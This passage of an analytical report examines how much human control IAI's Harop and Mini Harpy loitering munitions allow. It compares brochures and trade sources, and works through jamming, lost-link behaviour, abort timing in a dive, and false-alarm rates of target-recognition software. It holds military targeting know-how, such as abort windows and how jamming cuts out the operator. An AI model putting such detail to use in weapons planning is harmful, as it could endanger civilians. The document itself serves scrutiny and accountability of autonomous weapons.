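### Who "identifies" the target?

IAI's 2025 brochure is harder to interpret than this sequence. Its highlights include "autonomous platform operation" and, directly below, "man-in-the-loop attack, avoiding collateral damage". The platform is the aircraft, so these phrases most naturally mean that Harop flies itself and a person controls the attack.

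But in the general description, IAI writes that Harop uses its seeker to find targets in a designated area, "locate and identify them, plan an attack route" and then carry out the strike. Harop is the subject of all these verbs. People appear only in the next paragraph, where a remote "human-in-the-loop" mission control supervises the weapon and can abort. Someone who read only these two paragraphs could conclude that the weapon does everything from the search to the dive unless a person stops it, which would put the operator on the loop despite the "human-in-the-loop" label.

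Evidence from IAI and FlightGlobal counts against that reading. IAI uses "HAROP" for both the flying weapon and the whole system, and its 2017 announcement describes a Harop unit as launchers plus a mission control shelter. A statement that "Harop" identified a tank could therefore mean that the operator in the shelter identified it. According to the older product page, the operator "uses the video image to select a target, and to attack it". FlightGlobal also reports that the shelter's man-in-the-loop function exists "to approve engagements or abort attacks".

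IAI's other brochures are also informative, because the company advertises autonomy when a weapon has it. IAI calls Harpy "fully autonomous and independent" in its brochure of the same month, and IAI's *Mini Harpy* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement". Neither phrase appears in the Harop brochure.

On its current product page for Harop, IAI promises "detection, recognition, acquisition and attack" of many kinds of target. This wording, too, does not necessarily mean that software recognizes the targets. Camera engineers have long used "detection", "recognition" and "identification" for how much a human viewer can make out in an image: first that something is there, then that it is a tank, then which model of tank.

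Trade writers may have overstated Harop's autonomy. IAI wrote in its 2017 announcement that Harop "searches, detects, attacks and hits" targets. Airforce Technology, a defence industry website, has a very similar sentence in its profile, but writes that Harop can "automatically search, detect and accurately attack" them. The same profile also describes a person approving engagements from the control shelter, so the word "automatically" is weak evidence that Harop attacks without human approval.

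The operator therefore very likely selects the target and orders the attack. It is less certain whether the operator or the software first notices and classifies it. Bode and Watts say most manufacturers advertise software that proposes targets for an operator to approve. Harop's software may do this, but the brochure does not establish that it does.

### What Harop does by itself

IAI has acknowledged that some of Harop's functions are automatic. According to Vayu Aerospace, the operator determines the critical steps, such as when to attack and when to abort, while Harop carries out "its own automatic processes". IAI does not list these processes, but some are much easier to infer than others.

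Flight is the most clearly automated part of Harop's operation. Nobody has to steer the weapon to its holding area or keep it circling there, and a single operator could hardly manage several at once otherwise. Tracking is almost as clearly automated, since IAI says that Harop follows the target after the operator has selected it. The operator does not need to fly the dive by hand.

An image tracker can follow the wrong vehicle even after a person has chosen the target. Trackers typically follow a pattern in the picture, such as a warm shape against a cool road, and may switch to another vehicle if the chosen launcher drives behind a similar truck or smoke covers it for a few seconds. An operator who is still receiving video may notice the error. IAI claims an accuracy of better than one metre, but that figure describes how close the weapon comes to whatever it is tracking.

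"Plan an attack route" probably refers to another automatic process. Once Harop has a target's position and a desired dive angle, software can work out the turns and the descent. Donald (2009), in *HAROP loiters with intent*, reports that the weapon can attack in several profiles and that a near-vertical dive is especially useful in towns. If the rocket launcher is parked in front of a farmhouse, a weapon that comes in at a shallow angle over the road and passes slightly too high will hit the house, while one that dives from straight above will probably land in the yard. So if software picks the route, it can affect who gets hurt, even though a person picked the target. IAI doesn't specify whether the operator sets the angle, approves a proposed one or leaves it to the weapon.

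Harop is not an autonomous weapon under the US directive in any of the processes IAI has described, because an operator selects the target. Bode and Watts reach a similar conclusion about human-in-the-loop loitering munitions in general, because a person rather than a sensor reading triggers the use of force. A second mode in which Harop dives at radars without an operator would make it an autonomous weapon.

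### Does Harop also hunt radars by itself?

Boulanin and Verbruggen say Harop has the same two modes as Harpy NG. They list it as one of only four operational loitering weapons that can find, track and attack targets in complete autonomy. Their data set uses an asterisk to mark entries with conflicting information, and Harop's entry has none.

For the two modes they cite an IsraelDefense article, a Defense Update page about Harpy and the Harop page of GlobalSecurity, a military reference website. None of these is an IAI document. The claim goes back at least to early 2009, when IAI first presented Harop in India. One of the earliest versions is in *IAI predicts big UAV market* (2009), a blog post from a seminar before the Aero India air show. The post mentions an image of the new weapon "tucked into a corner" of an IAI presentation, and says that Harop has an electro-optical seeker "in addition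 to its anti-radar homing system", without attributing this to anyone at IAI.

Defense Update's *Israel Unveils “Harop” Loitering Anti-Missile Drone* also says, in different words, that Harop "augments" Harpy's radio-frequency seeker with a camera. The two texts are probably not independent, because both describe the airframe by the same three features (outer wing extensions, a longer nose and a canard foreplane) and compare the vehicle-mounted container with Harpy's in nearly identical sentences. One writer may have copied the other, or both may have used a common source.

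In a short StrategyPage item from July 2009, Perry (2009) repeats the three airframe features and says Harop has "two modes of guidance", rather than two seekers, with one mode homing on radio emissions. Perry also gives Harop a line-of-sight datalink of 150 kilometres, which relays "built into each weapon" can extend. In the Defense Update article, that datalink belongs to Cutlass, an earlier project in which IAI and the American company Raytheon put new sensors into the Harpy airframe. Perry apparently confused the two weapons, so the item is a poor source for Harop's equipment.

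Later profiles repeat the idea, and StrategyPage's *SEAD For The Frugal And Demanding* (2019) still describes an autonomous anti-radar mode alongside remote control. Airforce Technology's profile refers to "two guidance modes" and to "the electro-optical sensor of the RF seeker", a phrase that makes no technical sense and suggests that somebody merged two descriptions. ARMSNET's *Harop Israeli Loitering Munition Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, an anonymous database entry, recognisably repeats IAI's description of a camera-guided weapon but lists a "passive radar seeker" among its equipment. Several of the sources that mention the mode seem to derive from the same few paragraphs written in 2009, so their number overstates the evidence for it.

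Better-placed sources support a straight replacement. The IAI official quoted by Vayu Aerospace spoke of the "replacement of Harpy's radiation seeker". The Aviationist, which had IAI's help, also writes that the camera replaces the anti-radiation sensor and that human guidance replaces the autonomous targeting. In the sponsored Naval News text, Harop has a camera "instead of" the radio-frequency seeker. All three depend on IAI, which built the weapon, so they count as one well-informed source rather than three independent ones.

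Some reports from the time of the launch also support IAI's account. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, published in Flight International before the Indian presentation, describes an electro-optical sensor that an operator uses to select targets, and mentions no radar seeker. Donald likewise mentions only a camera turret in June 2009. Watts and Bode list only cameras as Harop's sensors, although they quote analysts who say it homes on radars by itself.

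IAI seems unlikely to be playing down an autonomous mode in Harop, though it could have a reason to, because some customers and governments dislike such weapons. The company openly advertises Harpy as fully autonomous, and it now sells Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition with both kinds of seeker. If Harop also had both, that claim would be false, and IAI would be giving up a selling point for Harop.

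The standard Harop very probably has no radar seeker, and therefore no autonomous anti-radar mode. A special version for one customer is harder to rule out. IAI had worked on a Harpy with a combined radar and camera seeker, which may be where the confusion started. But a claim that a particular army owns such a Harop would need evidence about that army's weapons, which the trade profiles don't provide.

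### Navigation jamming and datalink jamming

A weapon that needs an operator's approval also needs a radio link, so an enemy can stop its attack by jamming that link. StrategyPage writes that Harop "cannot be jammed" when it operates autonomously. Harop may not have such a mode, but resistance to jamming is a reason an army might want one.

In its 2025 brochure, IAI confusingly writes that Harop "overcomes challenges in communication with its immunity to GNSS jamming". A GNSS (global navigation satellite system) receiver calculates its position from the signals of GPS or equivalent satellites. The datalink that carries the video is a separate radio connection, so protecting the receiver keeps Harop on course but does not protect the video link.

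If an army defends the valley with a GPS jammer and a datalink jammer, a Harop that is immune to GPS jamming still flies to its holding area and circles there accurately. But the datalink jammer blanks the operator's screen. Even if the camera is pointing at the rocket launcher, the operator cannot see it or order an attack.

Other publications have repeated the confusion. Palladyne AI's *HAROP Long Range Loitering Munition* puts IAI's sentence under the heading "Communication Resilience", though the only threat mentioned in that sentence is GNSS jamming. Autonomy Global writes that immunity to GPS jamming enables Harop "to navigate and engage" under heavy electronic attack. That immunity lets Harop navigate, but engaging a target also requires a working datalink, unless the weapon attacks without its operator.

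IAI claims success against electronic countermeasures in general. In the Naval News text, it says hundreds of Harops achieved 98 percent mission success in conditions that kept other loitering munitions from leaving their launchers. The datalink may well have held up in those conditions, but IAI does not name the countermeasures or define mission success, and jamming that prevents a launch could have affected navigation rather than video.

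### If the link fails

IAI has not published what Harop does when it loses contact with its operator. The answer matters most at two points in the mission.

If the link fails before the operator has selected a target, Harop could keep circling until the link returns, climb to improve reception, or fly to a preset crash area. Harop has no landing gear or parachute in service, so if the link never returns, it will come down somewhere with its warhead. Harpy NG reportedly has a preset crash area to use if it finds no target. A similar rule for a lost link would be sensible, but there is no public confirmation that Harop has one.

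After the attack command, the weapon no longer strictly needs the operator, because it tracks the target itself. IAI could have programmed it either to continue or to break off if it loses the link. If it continues, it hits a target that a person approved, but nobody can stop the dive if a civilian drives up beside the target. If it breaks off, a strong enough jammer next to the target can stop every attack. An army fighting a well-equipped enemy would probably want the weapon to continue, while an army worried about civilians might prefer that it break off. Either way, the weapon would remain semi-autonomous in the American sense, since the operator selected the target before losing the link.

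A third possibility is that Harop could find and attack a new target by itself after losing contact, which would make it an autonomous weapon whenever someone jammed it. Nothing in IAI's public material suggests that it does this, and it would contradict the company's promise of a man-in-the-loop attack. But "man in the loop" describes the weapon with a working datalink, so a buyer would want the rule for a lost link in writing.

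Jamming is not the only way to lose the link. The Aviationist gives the datalink a range of about 200 kilometres, and radio signals of this kind travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. Engineers estimate the maximum distance with

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a ground antenna on a 10-metre mast and Harop at its ceiling of about 4,570 metres, d is roughly 290 kilometres, comfortably more than the advertised range. But Harop loses height in the dive. The table applies the formula to flat ground and a vertical dive at 420 km/h.

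| Distance from antenna to target | Height at which the direct link is lost | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 80 m | Less than 1 second |
| 100 km | 450 m | 4 seconds |
| 150 km | 1,100 m | 9 seconds |
| 200 km | 2,060 m | 18 seconds |

At full range, an operator with only a direct link would lose the video for almost the last half of the dive. Hills would cut it off sooner, while an antenna on a mountain would keep it going longer. Harop's on-board tracking can finish the attack after the link drops, but the operator can neither watch nor intervene. An operator who can control the weapon until impact at 50 kilometres may therefore be unable to do so at 200.

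### What satellite links change

A relay removes most of this gap. StrategyPage mentions another aircraft or drone passing on the control signals, which works because the relay flies high enough to have a clear line to both the ground station and the diving weapon. A relay is harder to arrange at sea. The Aviationist notes that ships operate far from land, without relays, and that the ship sending the commands is moving. IAI adjusted the communication channel for the maritime version, which it announced in 2017, but did not explain how.

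A satellite can serve as the relay. Before IAI showed Harop in India, FlightGlobal reported a satellite datalink that let an operator select targets throughout the six-hour flight. Autonomy Global reports that the most advanced Harop has "enhanced satellite connectivity" and can operate beyond line of sight.

A satellite high above the battlefield can stay in view of the weapon almost down to the ground, so the operator may be able to watch far more of a long-range dive. A satellite link can also be harder to jam, because the weapon can use an antenna that points upward and picks up less signal from a jammer on the ground. An enemy can still attack the link, for example by jamming the satellite's receiver.

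If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, the video takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and a command takes as long to get back. A Harop diving at 420 km/h covers more than 50 metres in that half second. Steering by hand with that delay would be very difficult, but selecting a target and letting the weapon track it is quite practical. Satellites in low orbit would cut the delay to a small fraction. IAI does not say which kind of satellite it uses.

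Better satellite links extend human control but also increase the need for automatic tracking. They do not give the weapon authority to choose a target, and the operator still needs a link of some kind to choose one. It is unclear how much they have extended Harop's range. Early reports put the airframe's range at 1,000 kilometres, but Autonomy Global gives 200 kilometres for the version with the improved satellite connection.

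## Mini Harpy: two seekers and a choice of modes

Mini Harpy combines Harpy's radar seeker with Harop's cameras in a much smaller aircraft. IAI (2019) announced it in February 2019, just before the Aero India show, and listed its weight as 45 kilograms, its range as 100 kilometres and its endurance as two hours. It carries a shaped charge of about eight kilograms, which focuses the explosion into an armour-piercing jet. In the sponsored Naval News text, IAI says that the warhead also throws shrapnel, which endangers people near the target.

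IAI designed the weapon for field units and ships. Its electric motor is very quiet, and crews can launch it from helicopters or from canisters on trucks or boats. According to Shephard's *Aero India 2019* (2019), IAI already had more than one launch customer. Army Recognition's *IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025) notes that neither IAI nor Israel has publicly listed any operators.

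The Aviationist describes Mini Harpy as a larger version of Green Dragon, another IAI munition, with an anti-radiation seeker added. Green Dragon uses a camera and dives on targets that an operator designates. Mini Harpy's camera guidance therefore comes from a weapon with a human in the loop, and its radar seeker does a job that Harpy does without an operator.

IAI now sometimes advertises a "triple seeker", as in an announcement republished in *IAI to Deliver Long Range Loitering Munitions* (Wylie, 2023). The company was counting the daylight and heat cameras separately and had not added a sensor.

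### Why a radar that "blinks" calls for both seekers

At the launch, Boaz Levy, who ran IAI's missile and space group, spoke of fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. An air-defence crew can make its radar blink by switching it on just long enough to look for aircraft.

At its advertised speed of 200 knots (370 km/h), Mini Harpy covers about 103 metres per second. If it is five kilometres from a radar when the crew switches the radar on for five seconds, it needs about 49 seconds to get there but loses the signal after roughly 500 metres. Harpy would break off at this point, and the radar would survive.

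A camera can still see the radar after it stops transmitting, but a camera alone would probably have been pointed elsewhere during those five seconds. Mini Harpy can detect the transmission with its radar seeker, then use its camera for the remaining 44 seconds of the approach. Levy also promised that the weapon destroys a threat "within seconds" of its appearance. That is plausible at this distance, but from 20 kilometres away the flight would take more than three minutes.

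### How the radar seeker points the camera

IAI says in the sponsored Naval News text that Mini Harpy can use both seekers at once. The radar seeker covers the entire hemisphere, while the camera shows only a small part of it. When the radar seeker detects a transmission, it measures the direction and the camera turns that way, a process engineers call cueing.

IAI does not publish how accurately the seeker measures direction, so this example uses an invented error of up to two degrees either way. If the weapon is 1,500 metres up and five kilometres from the radar, the radar could be anywhere in a patch of ground about 350 metres wide and 1.2 kilometres long. With the picture size and checking time assumed earlier for Harop, an operator could search that patch in three pictures, or about 15 seconds, compared with 42 minutes for the whole ten-by-ten-kilometre box.

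Cueing also lets an operator inspect the target before approving an attack. In the earlier example of a battery parked beside a village clinic, the radar's signal would turn Mini Harpy's camera toward the village, and the operator could see the clinic and refuse the attack. The picture may also expose a decoy, such as a small transmitter on a tripod. The picture is less useful for recognising a radar that friendly troops have captured, since the vehicle looks much the same whoever is inside.

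According to Army Recognition, when a radar shuts down, the operator can find it with the camera or use the same weapon against the battery's launchers and support vehicles. Switching off the radar therefore protects a crew much less than it does against Harpy. The target may also change during the attack, from a radar that matched a stored signal to a truck that an operator picked from the video.

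Bad weather removes part of this advantage. In the announcement republished by Wylie, IAI says the combined seeker allows attacks in severe weather. But daylight and heat cameras can't see through thick cloud, so unless the weapon flies below it, it depends on the radar seeker. An operator may still have to approve the dive, but would know only the type of signal and its approximate position, so the clinic would again go unseen.

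### Four combinations of seeker and mode

Two seekers and two modes give four possible ways to attack. The sources support them very unevenly.

The Aviationist is the only source that clearly matches each mode to a seeker. It reports that Mini Harpy can target transmitting radars "fully autonomously" with its anti-radiation seeker, while an operator guides attacks on other targets through the camera. The account relies on IAI's help, but it is plausible because Harpy already attacks radars autonomously.

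The Aviationist adds that in both cases the operator keeps control until the last moment and can abort. A Mini Harpy attacking a radar by itself would therefore have a human on the loop, at least while the datalink works. The engagement is still autonomous, but it has a safeguard that the basic Harpy lacks.

**Radar seeker, human in the loop.** The Aviationist does not describe this combination, but cueing makes it practical. The weapon would detect and classify the signal, then wait for the operator to inspect the picture and approve the attack. IAI's current product page lists a man-in-the-loop mode and does not limit it to the camera. Naval News' *DSEI 2021* (2021), a report from a London arms fair, describes a weapon with radio-frequency and infrared sensors that works while "always keeping the man in the loop".

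That "always" conflicts with The Aviationist's account of autonomous attacks, published months later. The arms-fair report was about navies that need to answer provocations without escalating a conflict, so IAI had good reason to emphasise human control there. The writer may also have used "in the loop" loosely, to describe an operator who can only abort an attack.

The best-supported combination is the camera with a human in the loop. *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, Lappin's Janes report on the 2019 launch, describes "man-in-the-loop electro-optical guidance" alongside the ability to lock on to radars. The Aviationist and Army Recognition agree, and Harop and Green Dragon already worked this way.

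None of these sources describes Mini Harpy finding a silent vehicle with its camera and attacking it without approval. European Security & Defence's *Loitering munitions update* (2022) says that Harpy NG, Harop and Mini Harpy are designed for "autonomous strikes" on air-defence or naval targets, but it doesn't name a seeker. It also applies the phrase to Harop, whose operator very probably selects every target, so the phrase doesn't establish that Mini Harpy can attack by camera without approval.

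| Seeker | Mode | Who selects the target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Autonomous | The weapon | Good: The Aviationist reports it directly |
| Radar | Human in the loop | The operator, after the weapon detects a signal | Fairly good: cueing allows it, and IAI does not limit the operator mode to one seeker |
| Camera | Human in the loop | The operator | Very good: The Aviationist, Lappin and Army Recognition all describe it |
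| Camera | Autonomous | The weapon | Weak: some of IAI's wording would allow it, but nobody describes it |

IAI also does not specify who chooses between the modes, or when. "As an option" could mean that the customer orders one version or the other, that the crew sets the mode before launch, or that the operator can change it in flight. A government that buys a version without the autonomous mode rules out autonomous use on every later mission. If the operator can change modes in flight, a commander who expects jamming could have the weapon switched to autonomous target selection partway through a mission.

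### Would it attack by camera without an operator?

An autonomous camera mode would matter more than an autonomous radar mode because a camera can show trucks, houses, boats and people as well as radars, which would give the weapon many more possible targets. In the wooded valley from the first example, the weapon would have to distinguish a rocket launcher from a timber lorry, and no one would check the identification before it attacked. If the lorry was misidentified, its driver could not escape by switching off a transmitter, as a radar crew can.

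The strongest evidence for such a mode is in the September 2025 brochure, where IAI advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types" just after promising immediate strikes on "emitting and non-emitting targets". Read literally, "all types" includes a tank that transmits nothing. Only the camera could find that tank, so a weapon that automatically searched for and engaged it would be selecting targets by camera.

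The word "moving" is weaker evidence than "all types", because some air-defence vehicles can transmit while they drive, and a radar seeker might be able to attack those without a camera.

But the whole sentence could also describe a weapon with an operator. The aircraft might fly a search pattern and sweep its camera over the ground automatically while a person watches the video. After the operator selected a tank, the weapon would track it and dive. A marketing department could reasonably call that automatic engagement. In the same brochure, IAI promises "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. Army Recognition paraphrases the sentence about automatic engagement and still describes a man-in-the-loop firing chain.

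Reading the Harop brochure just as literally would probably lead to the wrong conclusion about who selects the target, which is a good reason for caution. But that brochure does not advertise automatic engagement, so Mini Harpy probably does something that Harop does not. Mini Harpy's radar seeker is enough to explain the difference. The phrase "of all types" would then be an exaggeration, or a loose description of what the weapon can attack in its two modes combined.

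IAI is more direct on its product page, where it offers "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option". This is strong evidence that Mini Harpy has an autonomous mode, but IAI lists the dual seeker separately and does not connect the mode to either seeker. The claim would be true even if the autonomous mode worked only against radars.

If Mini Harpy could choose vehicles by camera, one might expect IAI to advertise this more clearly. IAI's Harpy brochure from a month later uses both "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", but neither phrase appears in the Mini Harpy brochure. This argument is weaker than it was for Harop's supposed radar mode, because autonomous attacks on vehicles are more controversial than those on radars, so IAI could have a commercial reason to be vague.

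IAI's wording therefore leaves open the possibility that the Mini Harpy can attack autonomously using its camera. More likely, the autonomous mode covers radars and an operator selects all other targets, as The Aviationist reports. A training manual or a purchase contract could settle the question. So could a demonstration in which a Mini Harpy with its datalink off found and hit a vehicle that was not transmitting.

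### When the radar goes silent during an autonomous attack

The two seekers can also work together in a single attack, so the four combinations do not cover every case. IAI does not publish what Mini Harpy does in autonomous mode if a radar's crew switches the radar off after the weapon has started toward it. The weapon could break off and circle, as Harpy does, prompt the operator to find the radar on video, or continue with the camera alone.

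If the camera had already locked on to the radar vehicle, continuing the attack would be fairly simple, because the tracker would only have to follow the target that the signal had selected. This would be an autonomous attack on a radar, with the camera guiding the final stage.

If the camera had not yet found the vehicle, the software would have to pick it out of the patch of ground the signal came from. The software would then be selecting a target autonomously by camera, though only within a small area where a radar had just been transmitting. In the example above, that area was about 0.4 square kilometres, compared with 100 for the whole search box. The smaller area reduces the chance of hitting a timber lorry, but one could still be parked beside the battery.

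A buyer would therefore do better to ask whether the weapon may ever choose between two objects in a picture without an operator. Asking only whether it "attacks autonomously by camera" could get a misleading no.

### How IAI's wording changed

When IAI announced Mini Harpy in 2019, it promised good video for the operator and control "up to the last moment", and did not use the word "autonomous". Vayu Aerospace's *IAI’s family of loitering weapons goes Naval (DefExpo 2020)* (2020) repeated much of this. The 2023 announcement mentioned neither an operator nor an autonomous mode for Mini Harpy. By 2025 the brochure combined "automatic search and engagement" with "Man in the Loop", and the current product page advertises full autonomy.

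According to Singsit (2026), in *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*, Palladyne AI will make and market the weapons in the United States. Palladyne's page uses almost the same words as IAI's product page, so it is best to count the two as one source.

The evidence that IAI gradually took the operator out of the weapon is poor, and the Mini Harpy may have had the same modes from the start. The 2019 statement already described a munition that locks on to a threat when it detects one and then attacks. Control to the last moment could mean that an operator approves the attack, or only that an operator can stop it. The Aviationist reported an autonomous radar mode by January 2022, well before the 2025 brochure. The product page is undated, so IAI may have written its line about full autonomy before the brochure too.

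Campaigners were worried about Mini Harpy from its first year. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, used it as an example of loitering munitions that "risk crossing the line" into lethal autonomous weapons. The report quoted Levy's description of a system that waits for a target to appear and then destroys it within seconds. PAX ranked IAI as a company of "high concern", partly because IAI had not responded meaningfully to its survey and did not appear to have a policy on human control.

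Levy's description was weak evidence, since it would also fit a weapon whose operator approves every attack, and IAI had promised operator control in the same announcement. The worry was still reasonable. The Aviationist's later account supports it for attacks on radars, but does not establish that Mini Harpy selects people or ordinary vehicles.

### Four figures for one battery

IAI's figures for Mini Harpy's endurance also vary, as the table shows alongside its wording about control.

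| Source | Endurance | Weight | Wording about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAI, 2019 announcement | 2 hours | 45 kg | Operator control "up to the last moment" |
| Naval News, undated sponsored text | About 1.5 hours | 50 kg | Nothing about who approves an attack |
| IAI, September 2025 brochure | 1 hour | 50 kg | "Automatic search and engagement"; "Man in the Loop" |
| IAI, current product page | At least 80 minutes | 50 kg | "Fully Autonomous & MITL capability" |

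The range is 100 kilometres in every case. At 100 knots, half its advertised speed, the weapon takes about 32 minutes to fly that far. That leaves 28 minutes for searching with the one-hour endurance in the 2025 brochure, or 88 minutes with the two-hour endurance given in 2019, about three times as long.

The endurance figures may differ for innocent reasons. The design gained five kilograms after 2019, and a heavier aircraft needs more power to stay up. Batteries also run down faster at high speed and perform worse in the cold. But the brochure and the product page give different endurance figures even though they list the same weight, range and warhead. IAI may have measured the two figures under different conditions or failed to update one of them.

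The reports from arms fairs need the same caution. In 2021, Naval News gave a weight of 40 kilograms per weapon and 400 kilograms for a launcher that holds 12. Twelve weapons alone would weigh 480 kilograms, so either the 400 kilograms excludes them or one of the numbers is wrong.

These discrepancies limit how much anyone can infer from a single word in a brochure, though they do not show that IAI is dishonest. IAI's published figures for endurance differ by a factor of two, even though endurance is easy to measure. "Automatic" has no standard measure, and a copywriter may not have considered whether it applied to the search, the choice of target or only the dive. The brochures are better evidence for claims that IAI repeats consistently, such as the two kinds of seeker, and for plain statements such as the offer of a fully autonomous mode.

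Independent researchers work from much the same material. Watts and Bode rely partly on manufacturers' marketing for their catalogue, so an entry can repeat a brochure's claim without confirming it. Bode and Watts write that gaps in public data fundamentally limit what anyone can know about the quality of human control over loitering munitions, and they urge governments to release more technical details. For Mini Harpy, the most useful detail would be a list of the targets it may attack with each seeker without an operator's approval.

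## Abort commands and automatic target recognition

IAI lists "attack and abort capability" among Harop's features and advertises "abort and re-attack capabilities" for Mini Harpy. In a 2019 statement quoted by Lappin, the company promised control of Mini Harpy to the last moment, including "cessation of attack at any stage". IAI's Harpy brochure mentions no abort function, which is consistent with a weapon that breaks off only when it loses a radar's signal.

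"At any stage" cannot be literally true, because a diving aircraft needs time and height to turn away. An operator can stop a dive only if:

- the datalink carries video down and commands up;
- the picture is clear enough to show that something is wrong;
- the operator is watching it, and not another weapon's video;
- enough time remains to notice the problem, decide and send the command;
- the weapon is still high enough to pull out, or at least to steer toward empty ground.

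An enemy can block abort commands by jamming. ARI points out that armies most need autonomy where communications fail, and that a human fail-safe is "structurally absent" in those conditions.

The picture also covers less ground as the weapon dives. At the same zoom setting, a picture that covers 500 metres of road from a height of 1,500 metres covers only about 170 metres from a height of 500 metres. The target becomes easier to identify, but a bus coming down the road enters the picture later.

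### A thirteen-second dive

IAI does not publish how Harop behaves in an abort, so the numbers in this example are assumptions. If the weapon dives vertically from 1,500 metres at a constant 225 knots (116 metres per second), close to its reported top speed, the dive lasts about 13 seconds.

If a bus pulls up beside the target during Harop's dive, the weapon will fall about 350 metres before an abort command reaches it. This assumes a total delay of three seconds for the video to reach the operator, the operator to react, and the command to reach the weapon.

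It still has to pull out. The radius of the turn is

r = v² / a,

where v is the speed and a is the sideways acceleration that the airframe can sustain. At three times the acceleration of gravity, r is 116² / 29.4, or about 460 metres. Harop therefore needs roughly 810 metres in all, so the operator has to see the bus within the first six seconds of the dive.

| Height when the bus appears | Time to impact | Height when the command takes effect | Result |
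|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 13 seconds | 1,150 m | Harop pulls out with room to spare |
| 810 m | 7 seconds | 460 m | It only just pulls out |
| 580 m | 5 seconds | 230 m | It crashes, but nearly 60 m from the target |
| 350 m | 3 seconds | 0 m | It hits the target |

The 580-metre case shows that a late abort can still be worth sending. Moving the explosion 60 metres might save the people on the bus, though it might also put the warhead into a house across the road.

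A shallower dive gives the operator much more time to abort. A 30-degree dive from the same height takes 26 seconds, and the weapon loses only about 60 metres of height in pulling out. An abort would then work even if the bus appeared four seconds before impact. But in a town, a steep dive is safer for the buildings around the target.

A Harop can be too far from its antenna for the operator to abort the attack. By the earlier estimate for flat ground, a Harop attacking 200 kilometres from its antenna loses its direct radio link before this dive begins. At 150 kilometres the link lasts a little longer, but the bus would still have to appear in the first half-second of the dive for the operator to abort in time.

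Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the operator can abort until a few seconds before impact, which is therefore more realistic than IAI's claim that the operator can abort at "any stage". A buyer should ask for the minimum abort height at each dive angle.

### Why a veto is weaker than an approval

Suppose an army plans 100 attacks, and in 20 of them jamming, a blurred picture or a distracted operator prevents any human decision. Those 20 attacks go ahead if the operator can only abort, but not if the weapon needs approval.

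An operator who must approve an attack also usually has more time than one who can only abort it. Before approving, the operator can usually let the weapon circle for another minute and look again. An operator who can only abort may have six seconds, as in the example above, and may spend several of them trying to tell whether the shape beside the truck is a bus.

An operator who must approve an attack needs a reason to go ahead, so doubt tends to prevent it, whereas an operator who can only abort needs a reason to interfere. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), psychologists have found that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. An operator may therefore find it easier to let a doubtful attack continue than to order one.

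Given the same information, an operator has at least as much control over a weapon that must wait for approval as over one that attacks unless aborted. An alert operator with an abort button may exercise more judgement than one for whom approval has become a routine click, but that difference comes from how careful the operators are.

An abort command is most valuable when the operator must also approve the attack, because it lets the operator respond to changes after approval. Harop's operator can do both. When Mini Harpy attacks a radar autonomously, its operator can abort the attack but does not approve it, if The Aviationist's account is right. The term "abort capability" in a brochure could refer to either arrangement.

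### What re-attack adds

If a loitering munition cannot re-attack, breaking off a dive usually means losing it. An operator who is unsure whether a shape beside the target is a person has to weigh a possible death against the loss of an expensive munition, perhaps with a commander listening. If the weapon can climb and try again, aborting delays the attack by only a few minutes. Army Recognition reasonably calls this ability a critical safety feature in towns and in operations alongside allied troops.

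Being able to dive again doesn't help with a late abort, because the weapon has to survive the first dive to make a second. Climbing back up also uses endurance. If Mini Harpy climbs at five metres per second (another invented figure), regaining 1,000 metres takes more than three minutes of the one-hour flight time listed in its brochure, and the launcher may have driven off by then.

IAI does not explain who authorises the second attack. If the operator has to approve again, re-attack gives the operator another chance to decide. If the first approval remains valid, the weapon could dive again as soon as its tracker finds the vehicle, even though the bus is still there. If the weapon can switch to a different vehicle on its second attempt, it could attack a target the operator never selected.

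### How software recognises a target

When an operator must approve an attack, automatic target recognition (ATR) software helps the operator find targets by detecting objects in sensor data and assigning them to a target class.

Suppose Harop's heat camera is pointed at the valley road. The software detects a warm patch that stands out from the road. It classifies the patch by comparing it with what it has learned from example images and calculating a score for each class, perhaps 0.85 for a rocket launcher and 0.10 for a timber lorry. It also tracks the patch from one frame to the next so that the weapon can follow it.

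Tracking does not require classification, so Harop can follow a truck that an operator picked even if it has no recognition software at all.

Classification is the hardest of these tasks to test. Engineers train modern classifiers on examples instead of writing out the rules, and ARI says that performance on unfamiliar images degrades unpredictably and without warning. A classifier trained on images of launchers in open desert might miss one under a net in a wood, or give a high score to a lorry carrying long pipes.

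A system that suggests targets can use the same classifier as one that attacks them. A score above 0.8, for example, might draw a box on the operator's screen in the first system and start the dive in the second. The two systems may look identical from outside, and changing one into the other may require only new software.

Even target recognition software that only marks vehicles with a box on the screen affects the outcome, because it draws the operator's attention to some vehicles and away from others. An operator may examine a marked truck closely and never notice the unmarked launcher behind it.

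### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a search area contains 5 rocket launchers and 500 civilian vehicles. The software finds 90 percent of the launchers and misreads only 1 percent of the civilian vehicles. On average it produces 4.5 correct alerts and 5 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

(5 × 0.90) / (5 × 0.90 + 500 × 0.01) = 4.5 / 9.5 ≈ 47 percent.

The software classifies nearly 99 percent of all the vehicles correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise "99 percent accuracy" even though most of the system's alerts are wrong.

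| Civilian vehicles | Launchers found | Civilian vehicles misread | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 500 | 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 500 | 60% | 0.2% | 3 | 1 | 75% |

The second row has the same software and the same launchers as the first, but a busier road. A figure from a test range therefore means little unless the seller also states how many harmless vehicles were on the range. In the last row, engineers require a higher score before the software raises an alert, which removes most of the false alarms, but the software also misses a third of the launchers it would otherwise have found.

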